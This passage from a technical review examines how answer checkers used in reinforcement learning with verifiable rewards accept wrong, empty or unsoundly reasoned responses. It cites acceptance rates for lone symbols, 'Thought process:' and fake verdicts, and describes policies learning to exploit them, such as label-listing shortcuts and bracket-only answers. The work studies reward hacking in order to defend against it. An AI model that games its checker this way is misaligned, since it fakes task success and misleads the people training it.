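The judge's real FPR was higher. It wrongly rejected 81 correct responses, so at most 419 responses were wrong, and it accepted 168 of those, or at least 40%. Elsewhere in the paper, Cai and colleagues report that this model solves 52% of MATH-500 before training. If that held for these responses, about 240 were wrong, and the judge accepted 70% of them while rejecting 31% of the correct ones. Whatever the true split, the counts allow a J of at most 0.04, which means the judge was almost useless for telling correct responses from wrong ones.

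The figure of at least 40% is not good evidence of how language-model checkers normally perform. The appendix does not name the judge. The paper describes its language-model checker as receiving the problem and the model's solution, and does not mention a reference answer. If the judge had no reference answer, it had to assess the mathematics itself, which would explain much of the gap between this figure and the 3% reported for TinyV.

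The 168 false positives also include at least one response that gives no answer. In the only example printed in the appendix, the problem asks for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... − 100, which equals −50. The response miscopies the sum and then writes empty boxes over and over. Accepting an empty answer is a different failure from accepting a wrong one, and the appendix does not report how many of the 168 were empty.

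### Why a checker accepts a wrong answer

Researchers have proposed several reasons why checkers accept wrong answers, and the best tested is the lack of a reference answer. Yan and colleagues ran the same models on VerifyBench with and without the reference answer in the prompt. Without it, accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9% for Qwen3-32B and from 94.0% to 75.8% for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-32B, the sum of the rates of accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones rose from about 8% to about 42%. The published figures do not show how much each rate contributed to the increase.

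Small size is another likely cause. In Huang and colleagues' data, the implied FPR was 5.7% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 2.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, with the same prompt and kind of training. But General-Verifier also has 1.5 billion parameters and matches the 7B model's rate, so a small checker can be strict if it is trained to check answers.

In apparent contrast, Yan and colleagues observed that larger models were more likely to accept incorrect answers, which they use to explain why wrong responses dominate VerifyBench-Hard. They give no FPR by model size, and their accuracy figures are mixed. Accuracy on the hard set rises steadily with size among the Llama 3 models, but among the Qwen3 models, the 4-billion-parameter version scores 72.4% and the 235-billion-parameter version 70.6%. Larger models may be more likely to judge two different expressions equivalent, which would help them recognize correct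 answers but also make them accept more wrong ones, though nobody has shown this here.

GPT-4o correctly judged only 78% of answers that were equations and 87% of those with several values. After reading the cases that checkers most often got wrong, Yan and colleagues concluded that the models often fail to understand what the question asks. They were interpreting examples rather than running an experiment, and their conclusion better explains why checkers reject correct answers than why they accept wrong ones. Their main examples are checkers that reject a correct list because the values come in a different order, or a correct formula because it has not been simplified.

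Whether a checker is generative or discriminative seems to matter little for ordinary wrong answers. The implied FPR is 1.8% for xVerify-3B, which is discriminative, and 2.0% for General-Verifier, which is generative. The two models also differ in size and training data, so this is weak evidence that the designs are equal. Huang and colleagues found a large difference between the two designs only with manipulative text.

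It is also unclear how a checker's false-positive rate changes as the policy improves. A stronger model's mistakes may look more like correct answers, particularly to a checker that reads the whole response or has no reference answer. Huang and colleagues tested language-model checkers on the output of one strong model, and Yan and colleagues pooled responses from many models without separating the results by model. A checker's rate on either set may therefore not hold as the policy changes during training.

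### How far to trust the labels

Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with those of two people, who independently judged 200 responses from each of five datasets. Cohen's kappa between GPT-4o and the human labels was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If about 70% of the responses were correct, GPT-4o and the human labels disagreed on about 3% of all responses.

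Labeling errors of that size matter as much here as they did for the rules. Suppose 2% of the answers GPT-4o labels incorrect are actually correct. General-Verifier accepts 86% of correct answers, so its measured FPR would be about 1.7% even if it never accepted a wrong answer. The true rates for the best checkers could therefore be well below 2%. They could also be higher than measured, because GPT-4o and the checker may both accept the same wrong answer, and that error isn't counted.

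The human check also covered ordinary responses, but there is no separate figure for those that the rules had rejected. GPT-4o probably errs more often on the rejected responses, since they include the conversions and unusual notation that make comparison difficult. If rejected responses made up a third of the total and contained all the disagreements, the disagreement rate among them would be about 9%.

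The two annotators were classmates who volunteered. They worked from the same instructions as GPT-4o, so their check could not detect wrong references either.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their own 1.5B checker on about 20,000 examples, keeping only verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o, and then scored it against GPT-4o's labels. Part of its improvement may therefore come from matching GPT-4o's judgments more closely, including the mistaken ones.

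VerifyBench is the more trustworthy test in this respect because people labeled its responses. Before they did, Yan and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to pick two apparently correct and two apparently incorrect responses per question. This selection could have concentrated the model's own mistakes in the sample, which may partly explain why Llama-3.3-70B scored only 83%, below much smaller models. The published VerifyBench results report only accuracy, so they give only an upper limit on how often a good checker accepts a wrong answer.

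## Answers without content that language-model checkers accept

Language-model checkers also accept responses that make no attempt at the problem, such as a lone colon, the words "Thought process:" or a bare statement that the answer is correct, even when the prompt contains the reference answer and instructions to reject anything unclear. Acceptance rates vary far more between models for these responses than for ordinary wrong answers. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 70B accepted such responses 81% of the time on average, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 accepted 6%.

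These false positives are easy to count because a response without an answer can't be correct. Every acceptance is therefore an error, and no person or oracle has to label the responses. The FPR for a given response is the share of problems on which the checker accepts it.

Ordinary accuracy tests miss the problem because models rarely write responses without content unprompted. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) sampled 174,760 responses from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and only 19 matched any of the 14 patterns they were studying. These responses become common when training rewards them, which is how Zhao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues each first found them.

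### What the empty answers look like

Some of these answers consist only of punctuation, a blank space or random characters. Others are phrases that might begin a solution, with nothing after them. A third kind claims that the answer is correct without stating it, sometimes adding that the writer has checked it or has special expertise. A fourth kind addresses the checker and imitates a verdict, a system message or an instruction to the grader.

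Zhao and colleagues used ten responses. Four were punctuation or a blank, and six were openings, including the word "Solution" in four languages. Huang and colleagues covered 13 classes of response, none of them openings, and drew one response at random from each class for each of 471 problems from the DeepScaleR dataset. Lyu and colleagues added openings to these 13 classes and tested the same response from each class every time, except for gibberish, where they used a new random string each time.

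Running a rule-based checker first gives no protection, because an empty answer that the rules reject still goes to the language model.

### How often checkers accept them

Zhao and colleagues paired each of their ten responses with 18,252 questions from five datasets. GSM8K, MATH and AIME are mathematics sets of increasing difficulty, and Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning also cover other subjects. The general-purpose judges all received the same prompt, which instructed them to answer only YES or NO, and to answer NO if the solution was incomplete or ambiguous. The specialised checkers used their own prompts. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for newer models.

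| Checker | Average FPR | Highest FPR for one response on one dataset | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
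| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |

The last column, from the same paper, shows accuracy on genuine attempts at problems, which barely predicts the results in the other columns. Qwen2.5-72B has nearly the same accuracy as Multi-sub RM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to check answers, but it accepts about two thirds of the empty answers, while Multi-sub RM accepts about one in a hundred.

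The acceptance rates behind these averages also differ widely between datasets. GPT-4o accepted 22% of the empty answers on GSM8K and 4% on AIME, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 5% on GSM8K and 28% on AIME. A developer who tested either model on only one of these datasets would misjudge its rate on the other.

GPT-4o's rate also matters because Huang and colleagues used the model as their oracle. They prompted it to explain its comparison before deciding, but they don't report how often it accepted empty answers under that prompt.

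In Huang and colleagues' probe, several models accepted bare claims phrased as explanations more often than any other class of answer. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, accepted them on 77.9% of problems, compared with 44.4% for lone symbols and 5.5% for gibberish. Specialising in mathematics seems to make checkers more likely to accept answers without content. Averaged over the 13 classes, Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 22.8%, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B accepted 3.7%.

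Training a model to check answers does not reliably help either. After Huang and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for accuracy, its average acceptance rate across the 13 classes rose from 12.3% to 18.8%. The rate rose in 11 classes, including claims backed by false authority (21.7% to 35.0%), and fell in two, including gibberish (20.8% to 10.6%). But only the fine-tuned version received the question in its prompt. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that including the question can itself raise the rate, so fine-tuning may not account for all of the increase.

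Huang and colleagues give two examples of how this fine-tuned checker went wrong. In one, the reference was 0.3 and the response was a single opening brace. The checker took the 0.3 from the reference, treated the response as the set {0.3}, and accepted it on the grounds that a set with one member is equivalent to that member. In the other, the checker copied out a long string of random characters and labelled it equivalent to 2,039,191 without giving a reason.

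### Single responses and the 2026 models

A class of responses can have a low average acceptance rate even if the checker usually accepts one response in it. In Huang and colleagues' probe, which varied the symbol from problem to problem, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 8.3% of lone symbols. When Lyu and colleagues tested the same model on 471 problems, it accepted a lone opening brace on 69% of them and "Thought process:" on 86%. In their audit, the rate for a single response differed from its class average by up to 67 percentage points. The rate for a single response matters more for training, because a policy needs only one response that works.

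This model would have looked excellent in an ordinary test. On 1,000 genuine attempts by the small Qwen model, half of them correct, its accuracy was 98.7%, so its FPR and FNR added up to only 2.6%.

Lyu and colleagues audited seven judges, including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which was released in 2026. This judge accepted a lone opening brace on 84.7% of problems. The next most successful responses were "Thought process:", at 3.2%, and an imitation system message, at 0.6%. Because the responses other than the brace rarely succeeded, the judge's average acceptance rate over all 14 was only about 6%.

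They also tried Qwen3.8-27B, another 2026 model, with the same prompt and settings. It accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, a single affirmative word on 0.4%, and none of the other answers without content. That is a large improvement on the older general-purpose models, but two models from one family are a small sample, and the difference between them shows that a recent model is not necessarily reliable. The researchers had switched off Qwen3.6's extended reasoning, so its rate could differ with reasoning on. They tested no proprietary models, and those in Zhao and colleagues' paper are now well out of date.

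A low rate on a fixed list of strings is only a lower limit on what a checker might accept. Zhao and colleagues found that small changes in wording had large and unpredictable effects. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted "Solution" 40% of the time and "The solution" 8% of the time. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that selected strings to suit each judge and obtained FPRs above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. They treat this as an upper bound. With more realistic additions to a response, judges built on Llama models had rates between 27.5% and 58%, while those built on Qwen or Gemma models never exceeded 23%.

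### Model size and the question in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the false positive rate (FPR) did not rise or fall steadily with size. It was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model still failed as a checker, because its verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's barely more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.10).

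Huang and colleagues found roughly the opposite for large models. On average across all 13 classes, Qwen2.5-1.5B accepted 6.2% of the answers, the 7B model 3.7% and the 72B model 1.2%. There were exceptions; for example, Qwen2.5-32B accepted 16.6% of the claims presented as explanations, while the 14B and 72B versions accepted none.

Most of the disagreement about the 72B model probably comes from the prompts. Zhao and colleagues included the question, and Huang and colleagues left it out for their untrained judges. When Zhao and colleagues also left it out, the rates changed as follows.

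| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B, with question | Without | Qwen2.5-72B, with question | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 12.8% | 0.7% | 87.6% | 0.0% |
| MATH | 22.1% | 6.1% | 78.7% | 2.8% |
| AIME | 3.9% | 0.0% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 9.0% | 0.2% | 51.4% | 4.9% |
| NaturalReasoning | 15.2% | 2.3% | 62.3% | 50.1% |

Without the question, the 72B model's rate on mathematics is 0% to 3%, close to the 1.2% in the other paper. The two papers still used different responses and differed in whether the judge could write anything before its verdict, so the match may be partly luck.

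Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that large models solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the response. Since the reference is correct, the two match and the judge outputs YES. A judge can't do this without the question, which would explain the drop. The researchers had noticed Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes solving problems this way.

If the hypothesis is right, judges should accept more empty answers on problems they can easily solve. Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o and o1 accepted more on GSM8K than on AIME, but Claude Sonnet 4, the model that prompted the hypothesis, accepted more on AIME. The hypothesis also can't explain why Qwen2.5-72B still accepted half of the empty answers on NaturalReasoning when it wasn't shown the questions.

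Withholding the question from the checker does not prevent all of these false positives, even in mathematics. In Lyu and colleagues' audit, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted an opening brace as the answer to most problems without seeing the question. Withholding the question also makes checkers somewhat less accurate on genuine attempts. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving it out for mathematics but advise caution in other subjects.

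### Reasoning and voting

A checker that writes out its comparison before deciding should detect that an answer has no content to compare. Zhao and colleagues tested this on four models by prompting each to reason step by step, sampling five judgments and taking the majority. The table gives the average FPR on the three mathematics sets with and without this procedure.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
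|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% → 87.6% | 22.1% → 51.6% | 3.9% → 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% → 95.5% | 78.7% → 81.0% | 54.0% → 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.1% → 77.9% | 85.6% → 42.5% | 82.0% → 7.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% → 96.7% | 87.7% → 82.8% | 89.1% → 57.4% |

Reasoning and voting made judges accept fewer empty answers in some cases and far more in others. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B had been one of the more resistant judges, but with reasoning and voting it accepted nearly nine in ten empty answers. On Multi-subject RLVR, they cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate from 51.4% to 5.3% but raised the 7B model's from 9.0% to 34.6%.

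Once they could reason, all four judges accepted answers without content most often on GSM8K, less often on MATH and least often on AIME, so acceptance fell as the problems got harder. This fits the hypothesis that judges solve the problem themselves and approve the reference answer. Reasoning would let a 7B model solve school-level word problems that it can't solve when it has to reply with a single word, but the model would still fail on most AIME problems, where its acceptance rate hardly changed. These results support the hypothesis better than those without reasoning, but the evidence is indirect until somebody reads the judges' analyses and counts how many contain the judge's own solution.

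Zhao and colleagues did not test reasoning and voting separately, and they also raised the sampling temperature from 0 to 0.2, so we can't tell from the table which change was responsible. If a judge accepts a response 10% of the time and its five judgments are independent, the majority accepts it less than 1% of the time; if the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the majority does so more than 99% of the time. Voting therefore makes the judge's more likely verdict even more likely, which only helps where the judge is usually right. At a temperature as low as 0.2, the five judgments would often be the same, so reasoning is the likelier cause of the large changes.

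Combining different models may give only limited protection because their mistakes overlap. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the errors of nine frontier judges are so correlated that the panel is equivalent to about two independent judges, though that figure is not specific to empty answers. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B each accepted well over half of the empty answers, so a panel of such models would often approve them by majority.

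### Why discriminative checkers resist

The two xVerify models, both discriminative, resisted Huang and colleagues' probe best. The 0.5B version accepted 0.1% of the answers on average and the 3B version 0.4%, and neither accepted more than 1.1% of any class. General-Verifier, a generative checker, averaged 7.7% and accepted 28.5% of the claims phrased as explanations. Lyu and colleagues found similar resistance in the smaller xVerify, which accepted each of their 14 responses on at most 0.4% of problems. Its accuracy on real responses was 98.5%, so it wasn't simply rejecting everything. Its prompt also included the question, so seeing the question doesn't make every checker vulnerable.

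Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for why generative checkers are more vulnerable to misleading responses than discriminative ones. First, a generative checker writes an analysis before its verdict, which a discriminative checker does not, and a misleading response can steer that analysis. If the response claims that an expert has confirmed the answer, the analysis may continue in the same direction and end in acceptance. Second, a discriminative checker learns only to separate correct from incorrect responses, which should teach it to ignore features such as tone and layout. A generative checker learns to produce whole analyses and may also learn accidental associations between style and verdict.

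Zhao and colleagues' results count against the first explanation as a full account, because they show that restricting a checker to a direct verdict is not enough to protect it. Their general-purpose judges could write only YES or NO, which left them no more room for analysis than xVerify has, and Qwen2.5-72B still accepted 66.8% of the empty answers. Adding an analysis made Qwen2.5-7B much worse, as the explanation predicts, but made Llama 3 8B better.

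Training on verdicts seems to matter more. Multi-sub RM is a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on 160,000 labelled examples to answer YES or NO. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, its average FPR was 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the original model, which also gave only a direct verdict. The prompts differed slightly, but both included the question and told the judge to reject unclear solutions. The labels came from Qwen2.5-72B, which accepts most empty answers itself. Multi-sub RM apparently learned from them how to judge real attempts without also learning to accept empty answers.

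The choice of training examples also seems to matter. Zhao and colleagues trained another checker with the same 7B model, format and prompt as Multi-sub RM, but added 20,000 openings labelled NO. Its false positive rate on NaturalReasoning was 0.7%, compared with 5.2% for Multi-sub RM. The difference must come from the data or from chance variation between training runs.

These comparisons show that training data can change a discriminative checker's resistance to empty answers, but they don't show whether a generative checker trained on the same data would resist equally well. Huang and colleagues' generative checker became more vulnerable after fine-tuning, while Multi-sub RM became less vulnerable, but the two also differ in size, starting model, number of examples and prompt. xVerify and General-Verifier differ in most of these respects too. None of these papers reports an experiment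 that separates the effect of design from that of data. Such an experiment would fine-tune one model twice on the same labelled verdicts, once with a written analysis and once without, and test both versions on the same empty answers.

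## Right answers accepted without valid reasoning

False positives are common under the stricter standard, which requires valid reasoning as well as a right answer. For one small model trained on answer-only rewards, annotators judged the reasoning unsound in 38% of the solutions that reached the right answer.

### Two errors that cancel

Suppose a problem asks for the area of a rectangle with a length of 12 and a perimeter of 34. Half the perimeter is 17, so the width is 5 and the area is 60. A model might instead write: "Twice the length is 24, and 34 − 24 = 10, so the width is 10. The area is ½ × 12 × 10 = 60."

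The model uses 10 as the width, but 10 is the sum of two widths, so its value is double the correct one. It then uses the formula for the area of a triangle, which halves the result. The two errors cancel, and the final answer of 60 matches the reference.

Better extraction or normalisation can't help an answer-only checker here, because this response and a correct derivation both give 60. If all eight rollouts in a group answer 60, every advantage is zero, even if half of them contain the two errors, so training doesn't favour the valid method. If some rollouts give a different answer, training equally reinforces every solution that reaches 60, valid or not.

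### How often right answers rest on unsound reasoning

The 38% comes from *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025). The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, for 200 steps on about 9,000 mathematics problems, rewarding only the final answer. They then collected four responses to each of 170 problems from four benchmarks, ranging from MATH-500 to olympiad questions.

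Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways flawed reasoning had led to right answers. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics then judged the responses, sorted the unsound ones into the draft categories and described any that didn't fit. They dropped five problems, one because it needed a missing diagram and four because they could not judge or interpret them with confidence. The final taxonomy has six categories.

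| Category | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Finding a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22 when the question asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting the rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the correct value after several invalid steps, with no derivation | 21 |
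| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that gives the maximum area | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

The 38% figure weights these flaws equally, though some are much worse than others. A teacher might take off one mark for not excluding x = 0, but a solution with a miracle step contains no argument for its answer.

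The categories add up to 131 solutions, but the 38% comes from the paper's comparison of human and automatic labels, which lists 152 unsound solutions among 403 right answers. This figure is 1 minus precision under the stricter standard. If the annotators labelled all 660 responses to the remaining problems, 257 had wrong answers. A checker that compared answers perfectly would then accept 152 of the 409 responses that were wrong or unsound, an FPR of 37%. The implied rates for rule-based checkers judged on final answers alone were around 1%.

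In one of the study's examples, the problem gives the position of a point after six rounds of a three-move procedure and asks where the point started. The model treated each move as a whole round, so it undid only two rounds. It still got the right answer because two rounds of this procedure return every point to its starting position, so undoing two rounds gives the same result as undoing six.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, also had people read solutions with right answers, but from existing Llama and Qwen2.5-Math models. Their annotators looked for missing steps, faulty logic, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts, and could disregard minor errors that did not affect the answer. That should make their standard more lenient, though it is hard to apply consistently. One false positive in the paper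 gives ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as 3.318 instead of 3.847, but the problem needed only the whole-number part, which is 3 either way.

The share of unsound solutions rose with the difficulty of the benchmark. On AIME, a competition for strong school students, the share was much higher for the general-purpose Llama models than for the mathematical models. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a lower share than Llama-3.1-70B. In one case, the Llama model wrote headings for seven steps, including one for deriving a formula, but did no calculation under any of them and still gave the correct answer, 245.

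When Wang and colleagues sampled more solutions per problem, the gap between automatic and human marking did not close. On AIME, unsound solutions were especially common when they counted a problem as solved if any attempt matched the reference, and less common when they used a reward model to choose which attempt to submit. RLVR resembles the first procedure because it rewards every rollout that matches. On a hard problem, the only accepted rollout in a group may well be unsound, and it gets the largest advantage. Wang and colleagues did not train any models, so they measured how often unsound solutions could be rewarded, but not what a policy would learn from those rewards.

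Stronger models make these mistakes too. The Miracle Steps paper tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 problems that its own model, in 32 attempts at each, had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning. Each of the four models attempted each problem once. Annotators found unsound reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These shares would be too high for ordinary problems, because the selected problems can be solved with bad reasoning. The o4-mini figure may also be inflated, because its solutions were so terse that annotators could not always follow them.

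### Whether miracle steps come from memory

A model that has seen a problem in its earlier training might recall the answer without being able to derive it. To test for this, the Miracle Steps study had the trained model answer without showing any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of samples, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83% of solutions with miracle steps and 63% of other unsound solutions.

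The difference is consistent with the model recalling the answer and then writing steps that don't lead to it. But easily guessed answers would produce the same pattern, and the comparison includes few miracle steps. The researchers describe the link as a correlation. If they are right that the model recalls answers, rewarding only the final answer on a familiar problem reinforces recall.

### What a reward for reasoning changed

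The researchers then trained a second copy of the same base model with a reward for the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point marking scheme for each training problem, and a small model learned to apply these schemes. Its score replaced the answer-only reward, and the other settings stayed the same. (Other methods check every reasoning step separately.)

Given 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the model trained on answers produced at least one solution with both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted on 26.7% of problems. The model trained on marking schemes did so on 62.6%. Gemini found miracle steps in 175 solutions from the first model and 50 from the second, a drop of 71%. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed solutions.

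The 71% excludes every solution that Gemini gave full marks under its own scheme. The researchers left these out on the grounds that this kind of reward could not have corrected them. However, a model trained to score well on marking schemes may have more of its unsound solutions excluded, which would make the fall look larger than it was.

The change is smaller in the human labels. Annotators found unsound solutions behind 152 of the first model's 403 right answers (38%) and 153 of the second model's 457 (33%). The second model improved by solving more problems soundly (304, up from 251), while the number of unsound solutions hardly changed.

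Gemini also judged more solutions unsound than the annotators did. It flagged 97% of the solutions they considered unsound and about 17% of those they considered sound, so roughly a quarter of its flags were wrong. It over-flagged both models' solutions at about the same rate, so its comparisons between the models are more reliable than its absolute counts.

The experiment is evidence that the reward affects how a policy reasons. It doesn't show whether answer-only training made the reasoning worse, because it compared the two trained models with each other and not with the base model.

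### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

The logic benchmark on which some models list labels provides more direct evidence about training. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a rule that explains the labels. For example, if train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a valid rule is that trains with a red car go east.

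The usual checker for such tasks applies the proposed rule to the trains in the problem and tests whether it produces the right labels. It therefore accepts any correct rule, however the model words it, but it also accepts "train 0 is eastbound", which gives both trains the right label without explaining why. Some models disguised a list of individual answers as a rule, for instance by saying that a train goes east if it contains car 0_1 or car 10_1, and so on through the individual cars.

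Helff and colleagues exposed these lists with a second check. They renamed the trains and cars, so that train 0 became t1, but did not change colours or other properties. A rule about red cars still works on the renamed problem, but a list of the old names matches nothing. They counted an output as a shortcut if it passed the original check and failed the renamed one. The test needs only the model's output, so it works on proprietary models whose reasoning is hidden. It would not catch a bad rule based on properties, such as one that fits the given trains by coincidence, because renaming leaves the properties unchanged.

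They ran the two checks on 1,000 tasks per model, 250 of them in the hardest tier.

| Model | Hard tasks solved with a rule | Hard tasks passed by a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0% |

GPT-5 nano would appear to solve about 77% of the hard tasks with the original check alone, well ahead of GPT-5. More reasoning made shortcuts more common for GPT-5 mini, which produced none at low effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high over all 1,000 tasks.

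Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in models trained without RLVR and conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with it. Their comparison of finished models is weaker evidence than this conclusion suggests, because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR also produced no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1 is more informative because it had the same kind of RLVR training as OLMo-3 but for longer, and it produced 13 shortcuts, while the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 produced none.

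The strongest evidence comes from two training runs of about 500 steps that started from the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model and differed only in the checker. In the run trained with the original check, rewards from the original and renamed checks moved together until about step 250. After that, the original check's reward kept climbing while the renamed check's levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. The policy had stopped getting better at finding rules, although its training reward was still rising. In the run trained with the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero.

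A checker that accepts lists of labels can therefore train a policy to write them. The evidence comes from one model on one kind of task, and listing labels is also an unusually reliable shortcut.

### Whether training favours sound reasoning anyway

Most unsound solutions in mathematics reach the right answer less reliably than a list of labels does, which supports a more optimistic view. Sound reasoning reaches the right answer far more often than flawed reasoning, so training should still favour it on average.

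Suppose a share c of the rollouts for a prompt are sound, and that sound rollouts get the right answer with probability a and unsound ones with probability b. The mean reward is m = ca + (1 − c)b. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, the average advantages are

$$\text{sound: } a - m = (1-c)(a-b) \qquad \text{unsound: } b - m = -c(a-b)$$

Whenever a is greater than b, sound reasoning has a positive average advantage and unsound reasoning has a negative one. With a = 0.9, b = 0.1 and c = 0.3, these averages are +0.56 and −0.24, even though about a fifth of the right answers are unsound. On a harder problem, with c = 0.02, unsound solutions make up 84% of the right answers and their average advantage is only −0.016. Training still favors sound reasoning, but it barely discourages unsound reasoning.

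*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defends this view with a theory and an experiment. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR on five mathematics benchmarks, counting an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning several times per solution. This is a weak point because Wang and colleagues found that even GPT-4o was poor at detecting flawed steps. The researchers also read many solutions and found that the model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning before RLVR, so a high share of unsound solutions afterwards is not evidence that training caused them. The theory covers only the prompts used in training and does not guarantee that the benefit generalises.

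The average also doesn't show how unsound methods differ from one another. A method that gets the right answer with probability s has an average advantage of s − m, so training reinforces it whenever it succeeds more often than the policy's rollouts do on average. Guessing rarely meets that condition. Listing labels meets it on hard tasks, because it always passes the original check and m is close to zero when few attempts find a rule. The two errors in the rectangle problem also cancel whatever the measurements, so that method always gets the right answer. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment that fits this account, in which a policy learned to exploit a reliable false positive triggered by the word "python" but not one that worked only half the time.

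To settle the question for mathematics, researchers would have to label accepted rollouts by method before training and at several points during it. If the optimistic view is right, the share of unsound solutions should fall when problem difficulty is held constant. If a particular flawed method succeeds more often than average, its share should grow. Changing the numbers in each problem would help separate methods from coincidences, much as renaming the trains did, but somebody would still have to read the solutions to find errors that always cancel. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical paper on when training raises the checker's reward while lowering correctness, proposes a correction that also relies on auditing some responses. The paper tests this correction on contextual bandits, a much simpler kind of learning problem.

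## What happened when real checkers were used for training

Huang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy several times with different checkers. Adding a language model to a rule-based checker raised the policy's average score on mathematics benchmarks by 2.3 points. When they fine-tuned that language model to check answers more accurately and trained the policy again, most of the gain disappeared. Late in that run, the policy learned to answer with a single bracket or a long string of random characters.

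### How the errors of a combined checker add up

Apart from the run with rules alone, all of these runs used a combined checker, in which a language model re-examines what Math-Verify rejects. Suppose the rules accept a share r of wrong responses, and the model accepts a share m of the wrong responses that the rules rejected. A wrong response can pass at the first stage, or fail there and pass at the second, so

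$$\text{FPR} = r + (1 - r)\,m$$

The second term can't be negative, so the combined FPR never falls below r, however good the model is. If r is 1% and m is 2%, the combined rate is 2.98%.

A correct response, by contrast, loses its reward only if both stages reject it. If the rules reject 14% of correct responses and the model rejects half of those, the combined false negative rate is 7%. Adding the second stage therefore removes some false negatives but adds some false positives.

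Accepting more false positives to recover correct answers can be worthwhile. On responses to DeepScaleR problems, the precision and recall that Huang and colleagues report imply a false positive rate of about 0.5% and a false negative rate of 6.5% for Math-Verify alone. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as a second stage, the rates are about 1.6% and 3.2%. Per 1,000 responses, the second stage adds about 5 false positives and recovers about 18 correct answers. These estimates assume that 54% of the responses were correct. With a weaker policy, the second stage would add more false positives and recover fewer correct answers.

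The value of m also changes during training, because it is an average over the wrong responses the policy writes. In tests on a fixed set of responses, the fine-tuned checker accepted roughly 5% of ordinary wrong answers that the rules had rejected and 30% of lone symbols. If a policy replaces its failed attempts with lone symbols, m rises from 5% towards 30%. The rules can't slow this rise, because they reject every lone symbol and pass it on to the fine-tuned checker.

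A developer can also require a response to satisfy both parts of the checker. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) does this for tasks in which an AI agent operates a simulated phone, for instance by sending emails and changing calendar entries. Its checker compares rigid fields such as identifiers exactly and uses a language model to judge flexible ones such as the text of a message. A wrong attempt is accepted only if it passes every check.

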